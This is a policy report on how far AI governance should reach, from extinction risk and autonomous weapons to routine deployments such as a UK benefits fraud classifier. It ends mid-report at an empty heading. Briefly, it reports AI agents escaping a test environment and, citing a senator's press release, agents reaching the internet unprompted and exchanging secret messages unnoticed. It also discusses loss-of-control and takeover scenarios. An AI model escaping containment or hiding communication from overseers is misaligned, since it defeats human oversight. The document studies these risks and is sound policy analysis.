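# The Scope of AI Governance: Headline Risks and Everyday Deployment Decisions

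## What AI governance covers and who makes deployment decisions

AI governance is the body of laws, standards, company policies and institutions that shape how people research, build, release and use artificial intelligence. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) defines it slightly more broadly, adding unwritten norms and the study of what the rules should be. The term covers a treaty on autonomous weapons, a safety test that a company runs because its own policy requires one, and the instructions a benefits clerk follows when software flags a claim as suspicious.

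Public debate about governing AI mostly concerns three headline risks: human extinction or a permanent loss of control over AI, weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention, and large-scale job loss. Hospitals, employers and public offices also regularly decide whether to use an AI system and on what terms, but few of those decisions make the news. People who work on AI policy disagree about whether governance should cover only the headline risks or these everyday decisions as well.

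Governments share AI governance with standards bodies and companies. Legislatures pass statutes, such as the European Union's AI Act, which came into force in 2024. The Act covers development, deployment, distribution and use, according to *Global tug of war over AI rules* (Chee, Koh and Lee, 2026). Regulators enforce the statutes; for the AI Act, these are the European Commission's AI Office, the European Data Protection Supervisor and authorities that each member state designates. Courts decide what the rules require in particular disputes. Standards bodies write technical specifications, which companies may adopt whether or not a statute requires it. Developers build models and systems, and deployers use systems in their own work. Both write internal rules, which for many decisions are the only rules specific to AI. Sastry and colleagues therefore count decision-makers at AI companies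 as "policymakers" alongside lawmakers.

Because many actors are involved, responsibility has to be divided among them. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), with Chinese and international contributors, proposes that responsibility should follow each actor's actual control over models, interfaces, permissions and applications, its access to information, and its ability to respond. This rule seems sensible, but applying it requires some knowledge of who controls what, and that changes as a system moves from development to everyday use in the workplace.

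### The life of a system

Sastry and colleagues divide an AI system's life into two phases, development and deployment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts, uses six stages, from data collection to monitoring after deployment. To find who makes each decision, it helps to follow a system through research, training, internal deployment, release, adoption and daily operation. These steps overlap, and developers often go back to an earlier one.

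At the research stage, a company's leaders and senior scientists choose which abilities to pursue and how much computing power to devote to them. Governments have some influence through funding, for instance by paying for computing facilities that academics can use. The new model should not yet have access to real-world systems. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) assigns a different safeguard to each stage, and the one for research is containment in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment.

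Training a leading general-purpose model means running vast amounts of text and other data through tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, then refining the result. The developer decides what data to leave out, whether to start the run and whether to let it continue. Outsiders seldom have a say, though governments have at times asked for notice. An American executive order of October 2023, since revoked, required companies to report training runs of more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued for requiring structured safety documentation before developers proceed with any run of reinforcement learning (training by reward and penalty) on a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time.

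A developer can deploy a model internally, for use within the company, before releasing it to the public, and may never release it at all. The company's own managers decide which staff may use the model, for what, and which tools it can access. Outsiders can hardly check those choices because, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the public and policymakers know particularly little about systems that companies use only internally.

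The developer also decides when and how to release a model, and the form of release matters as much as the date. A company can keep the model on its own servers and sell access, or it can publish the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, for anyone to download, after which it cannot recall them. At OpenAI, a board committee on safety and security "supposedly" has the power to halt a release, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the company. That doubt is reasonable, because an outsider can't easily tell how real such a veto is until the committee uses it.

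After developers release AI products, each employer, hospital or public office decides whether to use one for a task, which one to choose, and what it may access and do. These organisations rarely adopt a model on its own. GPT-5 is a model, whereas ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content processing. A firm may also build a customer-service chatbot on another company's system, so the developer and the deployer each control part of what the customer uses.

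Daily operation is the last stage and has no fixed end. Managers set thresholds and staffing levels, employees act on the software's output or overrule it, and engineers update the system when something goes wrong. These people may never have met anyone who took part in the earlier decisions.

### A benefits office and its fraud-detection tool

Not every system passes through all six steps. The British Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a small, specialised tool that has not been publicly released but illustrates the later steps. New claimants of Universal Credit, a state benefit, may ask for an advance if they cannot cover their bills while waiting for their first payment. According to DWP's official record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the tool assesses the fraud risk of these requests before the department pays. It is a classifier, software that learns from past cases how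 to sort new ones.

In *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, the journalist Sam Trendall (2026) traces how the department came to use the algorithm. Applicants once had to attend a meeting in person. The department then opened online applications, and in 2020 the National Audit Office, which audits public spending, found the online service vulnerable to fraud. The department responded with new controls, including, from 2021, the algorithm. According to the barristers' magazine Counsel, the model learned from DWP data on past fraudulent claims and gives each claimant a risk score. If the score is above a threshold, an employee reviews the available information and approves or declines the request.

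DWP stresses that a person always makes the final decision, and this is true of the payment. But the score and the threshold determine whose request that person looks at. Before the first caseworker opened a file, officials had to decide whether to score applicants at all, which past cases the model should learn from, where to set the threshold, what the caseworker would see, and how long a flagged applicant might wait. Later they had to decide when to retrain the model. In its *Universal Credit Advances Model – Fairness Assessment*, the department also considered whether to keep the tool running, so the deployer was assessing its own system.

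Other people mostly became involved afterwards. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee took up the case and received a letter from the department's top official. Campaigners pressed for years to get the details published. The campaign group Big Brother Watch reports that the department went to court to keep information about the model's data risks secret.

Choices like the department's are everyday deployment decisions, which are routine choices about whether, where and how to use an AI system, and with what permissions and checks. A choice is routine if an organisation makes it in the ordinary course of its work, through its usual channels. The definition excludes the choice to train a new model, because that doesn't concern use. It also excludes the release of a new frontier model, at least while the release goes through a special review, because that isn't routine. A manager at an AI company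 who gives a coding assistant access to the company's servers is making an everyday deployment decision, as is the benefits office.

The definition does not depend on the size of the effects, so an everyday decision can be important or trivial. A pharmacist dispenses morphine routinely, but the dose still matters. The fraud threshold is a setting in office software, yet it affects a scheme that paid out 1.4 million advances in a single year to people who had asked because they could not wait. Other everyday decisions are trivial, such as a shop's choice of chatbot to answer questions about opening hours.

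### Four questions of scope

"How far should AI governance extend?" combines at least four questions, though it sounds like a single question about how much governance there should be. People who talk past each other have often answered different ones.

One question in AI governance is which harms it should address. The World Internet Conference contributors sort the risks of frontier AI into five areas: misuse and crime, the integrity of information, critical systems, slower effects on society (in employment and education, for example), and catastrophic or existential risks. They judge that the first three have already caused considerable harm. They want responses to match the urgency and consequences of each harm, with quick containment for harms that spread fast, long-term monitoring for slow ones, and tests and limits before deployment for irreversible ones. The contributors exclude military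 uses.

A second question is which stages of a system's life the rules should cover. A rule can apply only to training, or only once a deployer uses the system on real people. The EU's AI Act covers both training and use.

Another question is which actors the rules should bind. The candidates range from a handful of frontier developers to every employer with a program that ranks job applicants. Sastry and colleagues, who propose using control over computing power as a governance tool, would exempt small-scale computing. They define who governs very broadly but would apply those controls to a much smaller group.

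The last question is how binding the instruments should be. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, twelve companies published or updated frameworks in 2025 for managing the risks of their most capable models. The report describes such efforts as largely voluntary, although a few legal regimes are starting to make parts of them mandatory. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a framework setting out how its practices line up with legal requirements in California and the EU, and acknowledged that some of its internal practices go beyond the law. Some requirements fall between voluntary commitments and law. Under the British government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*, government policy, not statute, requires central departments to publish a record of the algorithmic tools they use. The DWP published a record for its fraud tool, but with much of the detail about data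 blacked out. Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project, a legal charity, told Trendall that people who are refused information in this way under freedom-of-information law can complain and seek enforcement, but that nobody can do so under the standard.

A person can be narrow on one question and broad on another. Someone who thinks only a threat to human survival justifies special law for AI, but wants inspectors inside laboratories with the power to stop a training run, is narrow on harms and actors, broad on stages, and in favour of strongly binding rules. An official might want a public record of every algorithm used in government, however routine, but rely on guidance to get it. Describing both people as "in favour of regulation" hides these differences. OpenAI's published position is also mixed, since its main framework concerns the most serious risks while its safeguards start as early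 as research.

### How the dispute took shape in 2023

The current dispute dates from the spring of 2023. On 28 March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Three days later, four researchers who had earlier written a well-known critique of large language models replied in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (Gebru, Bender and colleagues, 2023). They argued that the harm comes from what people and corporations do when they deploy automated systems. They asked for regulation to enforce transparency, and called it dangerous to be distracted by a fantasised utopia or apocalypse.

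The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) set the terms of the argument on 30 May with the statement that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) replied that other AI risks were as important and much more urgent, and that attention should go to the design and real-world use of existing systems. Nature's editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* made the same complaint in June, and Price and Connelly (2023) responded to it in July in *Nature and the Machines*.

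The texts are less opposed than the headlines. The press release with the extinction statement also called it crucial to address harms that people already feel. Lazar and colleagues accepted that extreme future risks should be discussed, as long as they do not dominate the discussion. Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, argued that the doomsday risks are real and that present harms should be discussed too.

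Three years later, people still make the charge of diversion. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to break the arguments of guests on a popular technology podcast into their premises. On existential risk and jobs, optimists and pessimists disagreed about forecasts and about what causes what, but rarely about current facts. Podcast guests don't represent the people who write laws, but the finding suggests why more reporting of present-day incidents has not ended the argument. In any case, a forecast about extinction would not determine who should monitor a fraud-detection model.

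This report distinguishes two positions on that last point. On the narrow view, AI-specific governance should address only the gravest risks. Someone who holds this view can agree that a fraud tool may wrong people, but would leave the remedy to laws that apply whatever tool an office uses, such as those on discrimination and fair administration. On the broad view, AI-specific governance should also cover everyday deployment decisions. A person can hold this view and fear extinction as much as anyone. People on either side can disagree about how binding the rules should be, and those who hold the narrow view can disagree about which risks are the gravest. Both sides can accept that general law already applies to a benefits office, but they dispute whether that is enough when software makes part of the decision. Selman argues that existing principles of fair and lawful decision-making should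 govern these tools, and that the law must also change because lawmakers wrote it with human decision-makers in mind.

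## What existential risk, autonomous weapons and job loss include and leave out

People who want to limit AI-specific governance to the gravest risks usually mean existential risk, autonomous weapons and job loss. These terms need exact definitions if they are to determine what that governance covers.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A world dictatorship that nobody could ever remove would count even if it killed no one, and so would AI systems that took control for good and left people alive but powerless. A disaster that killed two million people would not count, because the survivors could rebuild. It would be a catastrophe, a broader term for very large harm that also covers extinction. "Loss of control" is existential in some cases but not others. If an AI agent escapes from its test environment and engineers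 shut it down the same afternoon, they have lost control of it, but without permanent consequences.

A lethal autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person approving each attack, even if a person built it, switched it on and chose where to send it. The definition doesn't require a frontier model, so quite simple machines can meet it.

Job displacement is the loss of paid work because an employer uses AI for tasks that people did or would otherwise do. The public worries about mass displacement, though nobody has set a threshold for "mass". The definition leaves out changes in the quality of the remaining jobs.

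### Looking for a common feature

Extinction and mass job loss are large harms by definition, but autonomous weapons are on the list however few people they kill. A drone that picks out and kills a single soldier counts because no person made that decision. Some harms that are not on the list are also large. When Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) built a scale of harm for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of 272 experts, they first set the financial threshold for the top level at $10 billion. They then raised it to $100 billion, citing an estimate for cybercrime, because some of the risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year.

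Irreversibility doesn't separate these three risks from everyday deployment decisions either. Extinction and deaths from autonomous weapons are permanent, but so is a death caused by a hospital program that gets a dose wrong. Job loss fits the criterion badly because many people who lose a job find another, though sometimes a worse one, and governments can retrain or compensate the rest. There might be no recovery if AI did nearly all work better and more cheaply than people, but that is a forecast about one extreme form of job loss, and most of the job losses people fear are less final.

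The remaining candidate is harm to people who had no say. Most of humanity has no part in decisions about frontier AI, villagers don't choose whether drones fly over them, and employees seldom get a vote on automation. This description comes closest to covering all three risks, although a soldier who volunteers for a war has had some say. But it also covers far too many other harms, such as those to applicants for a Universal Credit advance who did not ask for a fraud score. Saeri and colleagues asked their panel how vulnerable various groups are, including "affected stakeholders", such as consumers and employees who are subject to AI decisions whether or not they use the system. The panel typically rated this group "highly" or "extremely" vulnerable to nearly all of the 24 risks in the survey.

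Combining the criteria doesn't help much. If a risk must be huge, irreversible and imposed without consent, extinction qualifies, but autonomous weapons and job loss mostly don't. If any one criterion is enough, the hospital program, the fraud tool and cybercrime all qualify.

The difficulty, I think it is fair to say, lies in how people drew up the list.

"Existential" describes how bad an outcome is, "autonomous" describes how an attack happens, and "job displacement" names a part of life that AI affects. Because these categories describe different kinds of things, they overlap in some places and leave gaps in others. They are adequate for a list of worries but not a firm enough basis for a legal boundary.

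### Software that proposes targets

Suppose a program searches drone footage and proposes targets to an officer, who approves or rejects each one. It is not an autonomous weapon under the definition, because a person intervenes before every attack, whether the officer studies each proposal for an hour or approves one every twenty seconds. But the program determines which buildings the officer considers, much as the fraud score determines whose request a benefits caseworker opens. How meaningful the officer's approval is depends on the number of proposals per shift, the evidence on the screen, and whether anyone checks afterwards how often the program was wrong. Although people die as a result of these choices, commanders make them routinely, so they are everyday deployment decisions.

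The US military has used AI tools in the Iran conflict but says that humans make the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If that is true, this use of AI in war falls outside the headline risk of autonomous weapons.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A well-known dispute over military AI, between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense (now calling itself the Department of War), began with a contract term. Anthropic supplied its Claude models for work such as intelligence analysis and operational planning. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026), the company's chief executive, named two uses that its contracts had never included: mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. He called partly autonomous weapons, like those used in Ukraine, vital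 to the defence of democracy, and thought fully autonomous ones might prove critical too. But he argued that today's frontier models are too unreliable to power fully autonomous weapons, and that the necessary safeguards don't yet exist.

The department wanted no such exceptions. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the dispute based on the court's opinion. In January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, told the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. He gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept, and the company refused on 26 February. On 3 March he determined that using Claude in the department's systems presented a significant supply-chain risk, and on 6 March the department ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

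On weapons, the two sides' public positions were surprisingly close, but they disagreed about who may set conditions on use. DW reported that the department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it did not want to develop autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement and had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted is illegal. AFPI, a policy group that filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the appeal, argues that a supplier embedded in military systems cannot keep a private veto over lawful operations, and that those most accountable to the public should define the terms of war. This is a serious argument, since voters cannot remove a company's managers. But "lawful" is a weak limit where the law is out of date. For example, Amodei says the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI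 can now assemble them into a picture of anyone's life.

On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. The majority read the statute as covering the risk that anyone, for any motive, might manipulate a product to deny its function. Anthropic said it had no remote "kill switch", but the judges answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the department can't keep using an old one forever. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought the law was aimed at deceptive and subversive acts, not at a contractor who openly enforces restrictions the government dislikes. In August a federal court in California had set aside a separate designation of Anthropic under a narrower law. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the exclusion case. Morse (2026) wrote on 20 November, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed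 Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, that the court would probably agree to do so.

The list of three covers only part of this dispute. It includes autonomous weapons but omits mass surveillance, though Anthropic refused both in the same contracts and on partly similar grounds. The parties disagreed about a supplier's conditions of use, which also govern what a hospital or bank may do with a model.

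### What governments agreed in November 2026

Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade without producing binding rules. The latest week-long UN-backed talks in Geneva ended on 21 November. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), countries agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to making it binding. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had wanted negotiations on an agreement to start by the end of 2026, and Brazil and six other countries had proposed negotiating a rulebook. The talks fall under a convention ratified by 128 countries. It works by consensus, so a single government can block a deal. Activists blamed Russia and the United States, among others, for the weak result. The activists also say that armed drones able to strike targets independently have already been used in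 a few conflict zones, though not yet widely.

After President Trump met President Xi in Shenzhen that same week, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", SI being the administration's term for AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also quotes him as saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first rule would require human involvement in every strike on which a program advises, while the second would allow drones to choose their own targets once a general had ordered the offensive. Neither specifies what a person must do to count as "involved".

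In China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (November 2026) that no written statement released after the talks contained the agreement Bessent described. Neither side has explained how the agreement would work, according to Udinmwen in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). Until one of them does, it is hard to say whether the agreement covers software that proposes targets.

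### Losing a job, not getting one, and being managed by software

If a warehouse company replaces the clerks who plan deliveries with AI, it displaces them. If it uses AI to rank applicants for jobs that still exist, the number of people in work stays the same, though some jobs may go to the wrong applicants. The company may also keep its warehouse staff but use software to set their pace, assign their shifts and select the slowest for dismissal. A worker dismissed this way and replaced by another person has lost her job because of AI, but she has not been displaced in the sense that worries economists.

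The headline risk of job loss leaves out algorithmic hiring and supervision, even though they concern work. The survey by Saeri and colleagues uses a broader category, "inequality and unemployment", which includes automated jobs, worse jobs and exploitative dependence of workers on their employers. Someone who wants governance to protect "jobs" could mean only preventing job loss or also protecting workers from these other harms, and the two aims call for different rules.

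Displacement is hard to see in the figures so far. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen at Stanford (August 2026) found in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. In France, permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in AI-exposed occupations since late 2022, but the Banque de France (October 2026) found no discernible fall in total headcount in *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people*.

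Statistics Canada was more sceptical, finding little evidence that AI is to blame for the decline in youth hiring in Canada, according to CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026). Youth hiring also fell in Canadian jobs with little exposure to AI, as Head Topics reported in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November 2026). This suggests that something else caused at least part of the drop.

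These findings can all be true. Employers in exposed occupations may be hiring fewer beginners while keeping their existing staff, at a time when young people are struggling to find work for other reasons too. None of the three studies shows mass job loss so far, but they can't rule it out later, since employers are still working out what to do with models that keep improving.

The French result also shows why the definition of displacement matters. If an employer never advertises a job that a graduate would have taken, she loses an opportunity without being dismissed, and a law requiring notice of AI-related layoffs would not cover her. The definition used here does, because it includes work that people would otherwise do. A definition based on layoffs would miss the loss of these openings, the change for which there is currently the most evidence.

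### How 272 experts ranked 24 risks

Another way to find the gravest risks is to ask people who study them. Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts give ratings anonymously, read a summary of the others' ratings and reasons, and may then revise their own. They ran three rounds, in September, October and November 2025. The 272 participants worked in 37 countries, and 214 completed every round. Participants rated 24 risks for the five years to late 2030. Earlier researchers had distilled these risks from 1,725 entries in 74 frameworks.

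The experts rated each risk in their own field under two scenarios. In "business as usual", organisations and governments add no new AI-specific measures, while in "pragmatic mitigations" they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. For each scenario, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible (scored 1) to catastrophic (scored 5). Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something intangible, such as democracy or privacy.

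The five risks with the highest mean severity under business as usual were these:

| Risk | Mean severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, with mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
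| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

"Dangerous capabilities" are abilities, such as deception or weapons design, that could cause mass harm through misuse, accident or an AI system's conflicting goals. "Competitive dynamics" refers to a race in which developers or states release unsafe systems to get ahead. The order within the five means very little because their scores differ by at most 0.05.

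The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe under business as usual. Mitigations lowered the mean severity of every risk by between 0.36 and 0.53 points, but the chance of catastrophe stayed above 10% for five: dangerous capabilities (12%), weapons and cyberattacks (12%), environmental harm (12%), inequality and unemployment (11%), and power centralisation (11%). It did not fall below 5% for any risk.

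The risk closest to everyday deployment is probably "overreliance and unsafe use", which covers people who trust AI too much, for instance in a medical emergency. It ranked 20th by severity, but eighth when all the experts picked the three risks that worried them most. Saeri and colleagues suggest two explanations. People may choose risks that are prominent in their minds but outside their expertise, or they may care about something that the severity scale doesn't capture. The second seems plausible for a harm that consists of many small misjudgments, since the scale's top levels describe mass casualties and collapse. But the study doesn't establish which explanation is right, so it gives no grounds for treating the eighth place as a truer measure of the panel's opinion than the 20th.

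### How far to trust the numbers

The 21% chance of catastrophe in this survey summarizes what specialists believe. It is not a measured frequency, and there is no record of past AI catastrophes to check it against. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that domain experts often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do, and that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried. Forecasting tournaments have put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%. Much of that gap comes from how catastrophe is defined, since one tournament set the threshold at about 800 million deaths and this survey set it at one million.

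The scale also puts very different outcomes on the same level. It counts a loss of $100 billion, about the cost of one very destructive hurricane, as catastrophic, alongside a million deaths and the permanent entrenchment of authoritarian rule worldwide. Saeri and colleagues concede that the last of these might belong closer to 100 million deaths. Two experts could therefore give a risk the same score while imagining quite different disasters. Small changes to the thresholds could also move a risk across the 10% line and change the count of 18. Readers can't add the 18 probabilities together, because a single event could cause several of the catastrophes.

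The comparison between scenarios is even less precise, because the survey described "pragmatic mitigations" in a single sentence and each expert had to imagine the policies. The fall from 21.5% to 12% for dangerous capabilities shows that the panel expected sensible measures to help, but it doesn't show which measures they expected to work.

### The list of three as a boundary

Even allowing for considerable error, the survey does not fit well with the view that the three headline risks are the gravest. Existential risk has no entry of its own, and the closest entries are dangerous capabilities and misalignment (the risk that AI systems pursue goals that conflict with human ones). Autonomous weapons share an entry with cyberattacks and biological weapons, so that entry's high score can't be attributed to them alone. Unemployment is not in the top five, although it is one of the five risks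 that stayed above 10% with mitigations.

Power centralisation and false information rank high but are not on the list. Power centralisation could become an existential risk if it went far enough and lasted, and some researchers fear that a gradual loss of human influence could lead there without any dramatic event. But the survey's description covers any AI-driven concentration of power and resources in a few hands, and most such cases would be far from existential. False information is further from the headline risks. The entry covers falsehoods that AI systems produce or spread inadvertently, with deliberate disinformation as a separate risk. These errors reach people through ordinary use, when a chatbot gets a medicine or a legal deadline wrong and someone acts on the answer.

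A supporter of the narrow view could replace the list with a threshold and apply special rules to any risk with a high enough chance of catastrophe. That would be more principled, but the result depends heavily on the threshold. In the survey, 18 of the 24 risks pass at 10% under business as usual, and all of them pass at 5%, so neither cutoff keeps the view narrow. A threshold that counted only extinction and permanent loss of control would keep it narrow, but it would exclude most job loss and most autonomous weapons. This second option is more coherent, but it needs an argument for treating extreme harms separately, and the popularity of the three headline risks doesn't provide one.

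This evidence does not establish the broad view, because a risk can be grave without being best handled at the point of use. The panel instead assigned the highest responsibility for most risks to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. Saeri and colleagues argue that for the most severe harms, deployers or users would act too late or on too small a scale. They still report that deployers have moderate to high responsibility for many risks, as an additional layer of defence.

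## The case for confining governance to the gravest risks

Two groups defend the narrow view, with quite different aims. Supporters of the catastrophe-only version want AI-specific rules only for catastrophic risks, so that hospitals, shops and public offices stay free to use AI under the laws that already bind them. Supporters of the prevention-first version think that preventing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly all mental work, matters more than any other aim of AI policy.

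The Trump administration comes close to confining AI governance to catastrophic risks. An executive order of December 2025 called for a "minimally burdensome national standard" for AI (Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). Ten months later, after several safety incidents, President Trump's new Super Intelligence Force announced that all AI companies must report and fix such incidents immediately (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). But the match is loose, because Trump has resisted calls for greater oversight, which anyone worried about catastrophe would presumably welcome (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). A person can also want a law on frontier models without wanting to limit governance to catastrophic risks. Knapp (2026), in *Congress needs an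 AI framework now*, argues for such a law on behalf of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, but accepts that states keep their authority over matters such as child safety.

The prevention-first version is more clearly associated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in Berkeley. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, two of its researchers, Barnett and Scher (2025), expect that if companies build superintelligence soon, people will by default lose control of it and probably go extinct as a result. They want governments to build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to monitor and stop dangerous AI work anywhere in the world, for instance through controls on specialised chips. Governments would eventually use it to impose a "Halt", a worldwide moratorium on frontier AI that could last decades, until researchers had good reason to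 think the work could safely resume.

Barnett and Scher rate the Halt and three alternatives on the risk of loss of control, misuse, war and harmful lock-in, such as lasting authoritarian rule. They give the Halt a medium rating for lock-in and low ratings for the other three. They give light regulation of private companies, which is roughly today's arrangement, high ratings for loss of control and misuse, and call it "extremely unsafe". The criteria don't include unfair hiring software or wrongly refused benefits, so a plan could do nothing about either and still come out best.

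### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Prevention-first ideas reached the US Congress in September 2026. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September and unveiled it on 23 September. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders' office, cites recent incidents to justify the bill. It says that more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI got onto the internet on their own and exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages, and that the company took nearly two weeks to notice.

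*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, defines a system as superintelligence if it matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or if someone could easily modify it to do so. A system also qualifies if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, which includes overthrowing the US government. The bill would ban such systems permanently. It would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. After that, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), companies would have to submit plans before developing a system and get approval before releasing it. Individuals who broke the rules could face up to 20 years in prison. Companies could face the "corporate death penalty", which presumably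 means forced dissolution.

The most important part of the bill for everyday use is its ban on "precursor" traits, which "could lead to" superintelligence. The text lists six, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical reading in a libertarian magazine. The bill would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of these traits, and the ban covers deployment inside a company. One trait is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Roll Call reports that others include the ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, to deceive humans and to modify the system's own functions. The sponsors said in their press release that today's models can automate research, so Reason concludes that the bill would outlaw what the leading companies have already built.

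If that reading is right, the bill covers a narrow range of harms but a very broad range of actors. A law firm that drafts contracts with a frontier model would apparently be deploying a system with a forbidden trait, even though the firm isn't building AI. The British benefits department's fraud classifier would not be covered, because it has none of the forbidden traits. Casar said that the bill would not pause all AI, and he seems to be right about small tools like this one. But a law aimed at preventing extinction could still restrict which software an ordinary office may use, and supporters of governing only catastrophic risks want to avoid that kind of interference.

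Sanders himself doesn't treat every other harm as secondary. In *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, published by his office about an earlier bill, his co-sponsor Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez cited government surveillance, sexual deepfakes and higher electricity bills.

Several current employees of leading AI companies endorsed the superintelligence ban, but Cappelletti thinks it is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Some people who share the sponsors' worry think the bill goes too far. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but asked for "a more measured approach". Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, supports an AI agency and perhaps a temporary pause, even one lasting years, but opposes a permanent, unilateral ban. In November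 Casar said that a priority for the next Congress should be a "skinny bill" covering only recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI.

### The argument in four premises

The usual case for the narrow view rests on these claims:

1. Regulators and lawmakers have limited time and skill, so work on one kind of AI rule leaves less for another.
2. Nobody can compensate the victims of a catastrophe afterwards, whereas a person who suffers an ordinary harm can go to court.
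3. Consumer, discrimination and product law already covers everyday uses of AI.
4. Rules on every use burden many small deployers, while rules on frontier models bind a few rich companies.

The conclusion is that governments should write AI-specific rules only for the gravest risks. The catastrophe-only version of the argument needs all four premises. The prevention-first version does not need the claims about existing law and compliance costs. Even if consumer law worked badly and small firms could easily cope with new rules, extinction would still be worse than anything those rules would prevent. This version instead requires that the chance of extinction is high enough, and that governments can reduce it by enough, to outweigh everything else.

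### Scarce capacity

Recent experience in Washington makes the premise about capacity plausible. The executive order of December 2025 gave several federal agencies until 11 March to complete tasks related to AI, and by Jung's account only the Department of Justice met the deadline. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, was supposed to explain how that law applies to AI. In June its statement was more than two months late. The agencies may have lacked interest rather than staff, but either way they did not finish a fairly short list of tasks on time. Congress also has limited capacity. Knapp complains that it uses its political capital on whether federal law should override state law, instead of on oversight measures with broader support.

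But regulators don't all need staff with the same skills. An employment lawyer who stops investigating hiring software cannot then test whether a frontier model would help someone build a biological weapon. A rule on medical software would add to the work of hospital inspectors, who already know hospitals, without taking anyone from an office that evaluates frontier models. Governments can also hire more people and charge the cost to the companies they supervise.

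The reply is that governing the gravest risks and governing everyday deployment do draw on some of the same resources. Few people understand machine learning well enough to question a developer's engineers, and most of them work for the developers. Ministers' attention and legislative time are also limited. This is a good reply, but it supports a weaker conclusion than the premise does. A government has reason to be careful about where it sends its few machine-learning specialists, and a legislature has reason to take the most urgent bill first, but neither has been given a reason to stop a hospital inspector from asking about the hospital's software. Experiments on whether talk of extinction crowds out concern about present harms deal with public attention, which is a separate resource.

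### Harm that nobody can compensate

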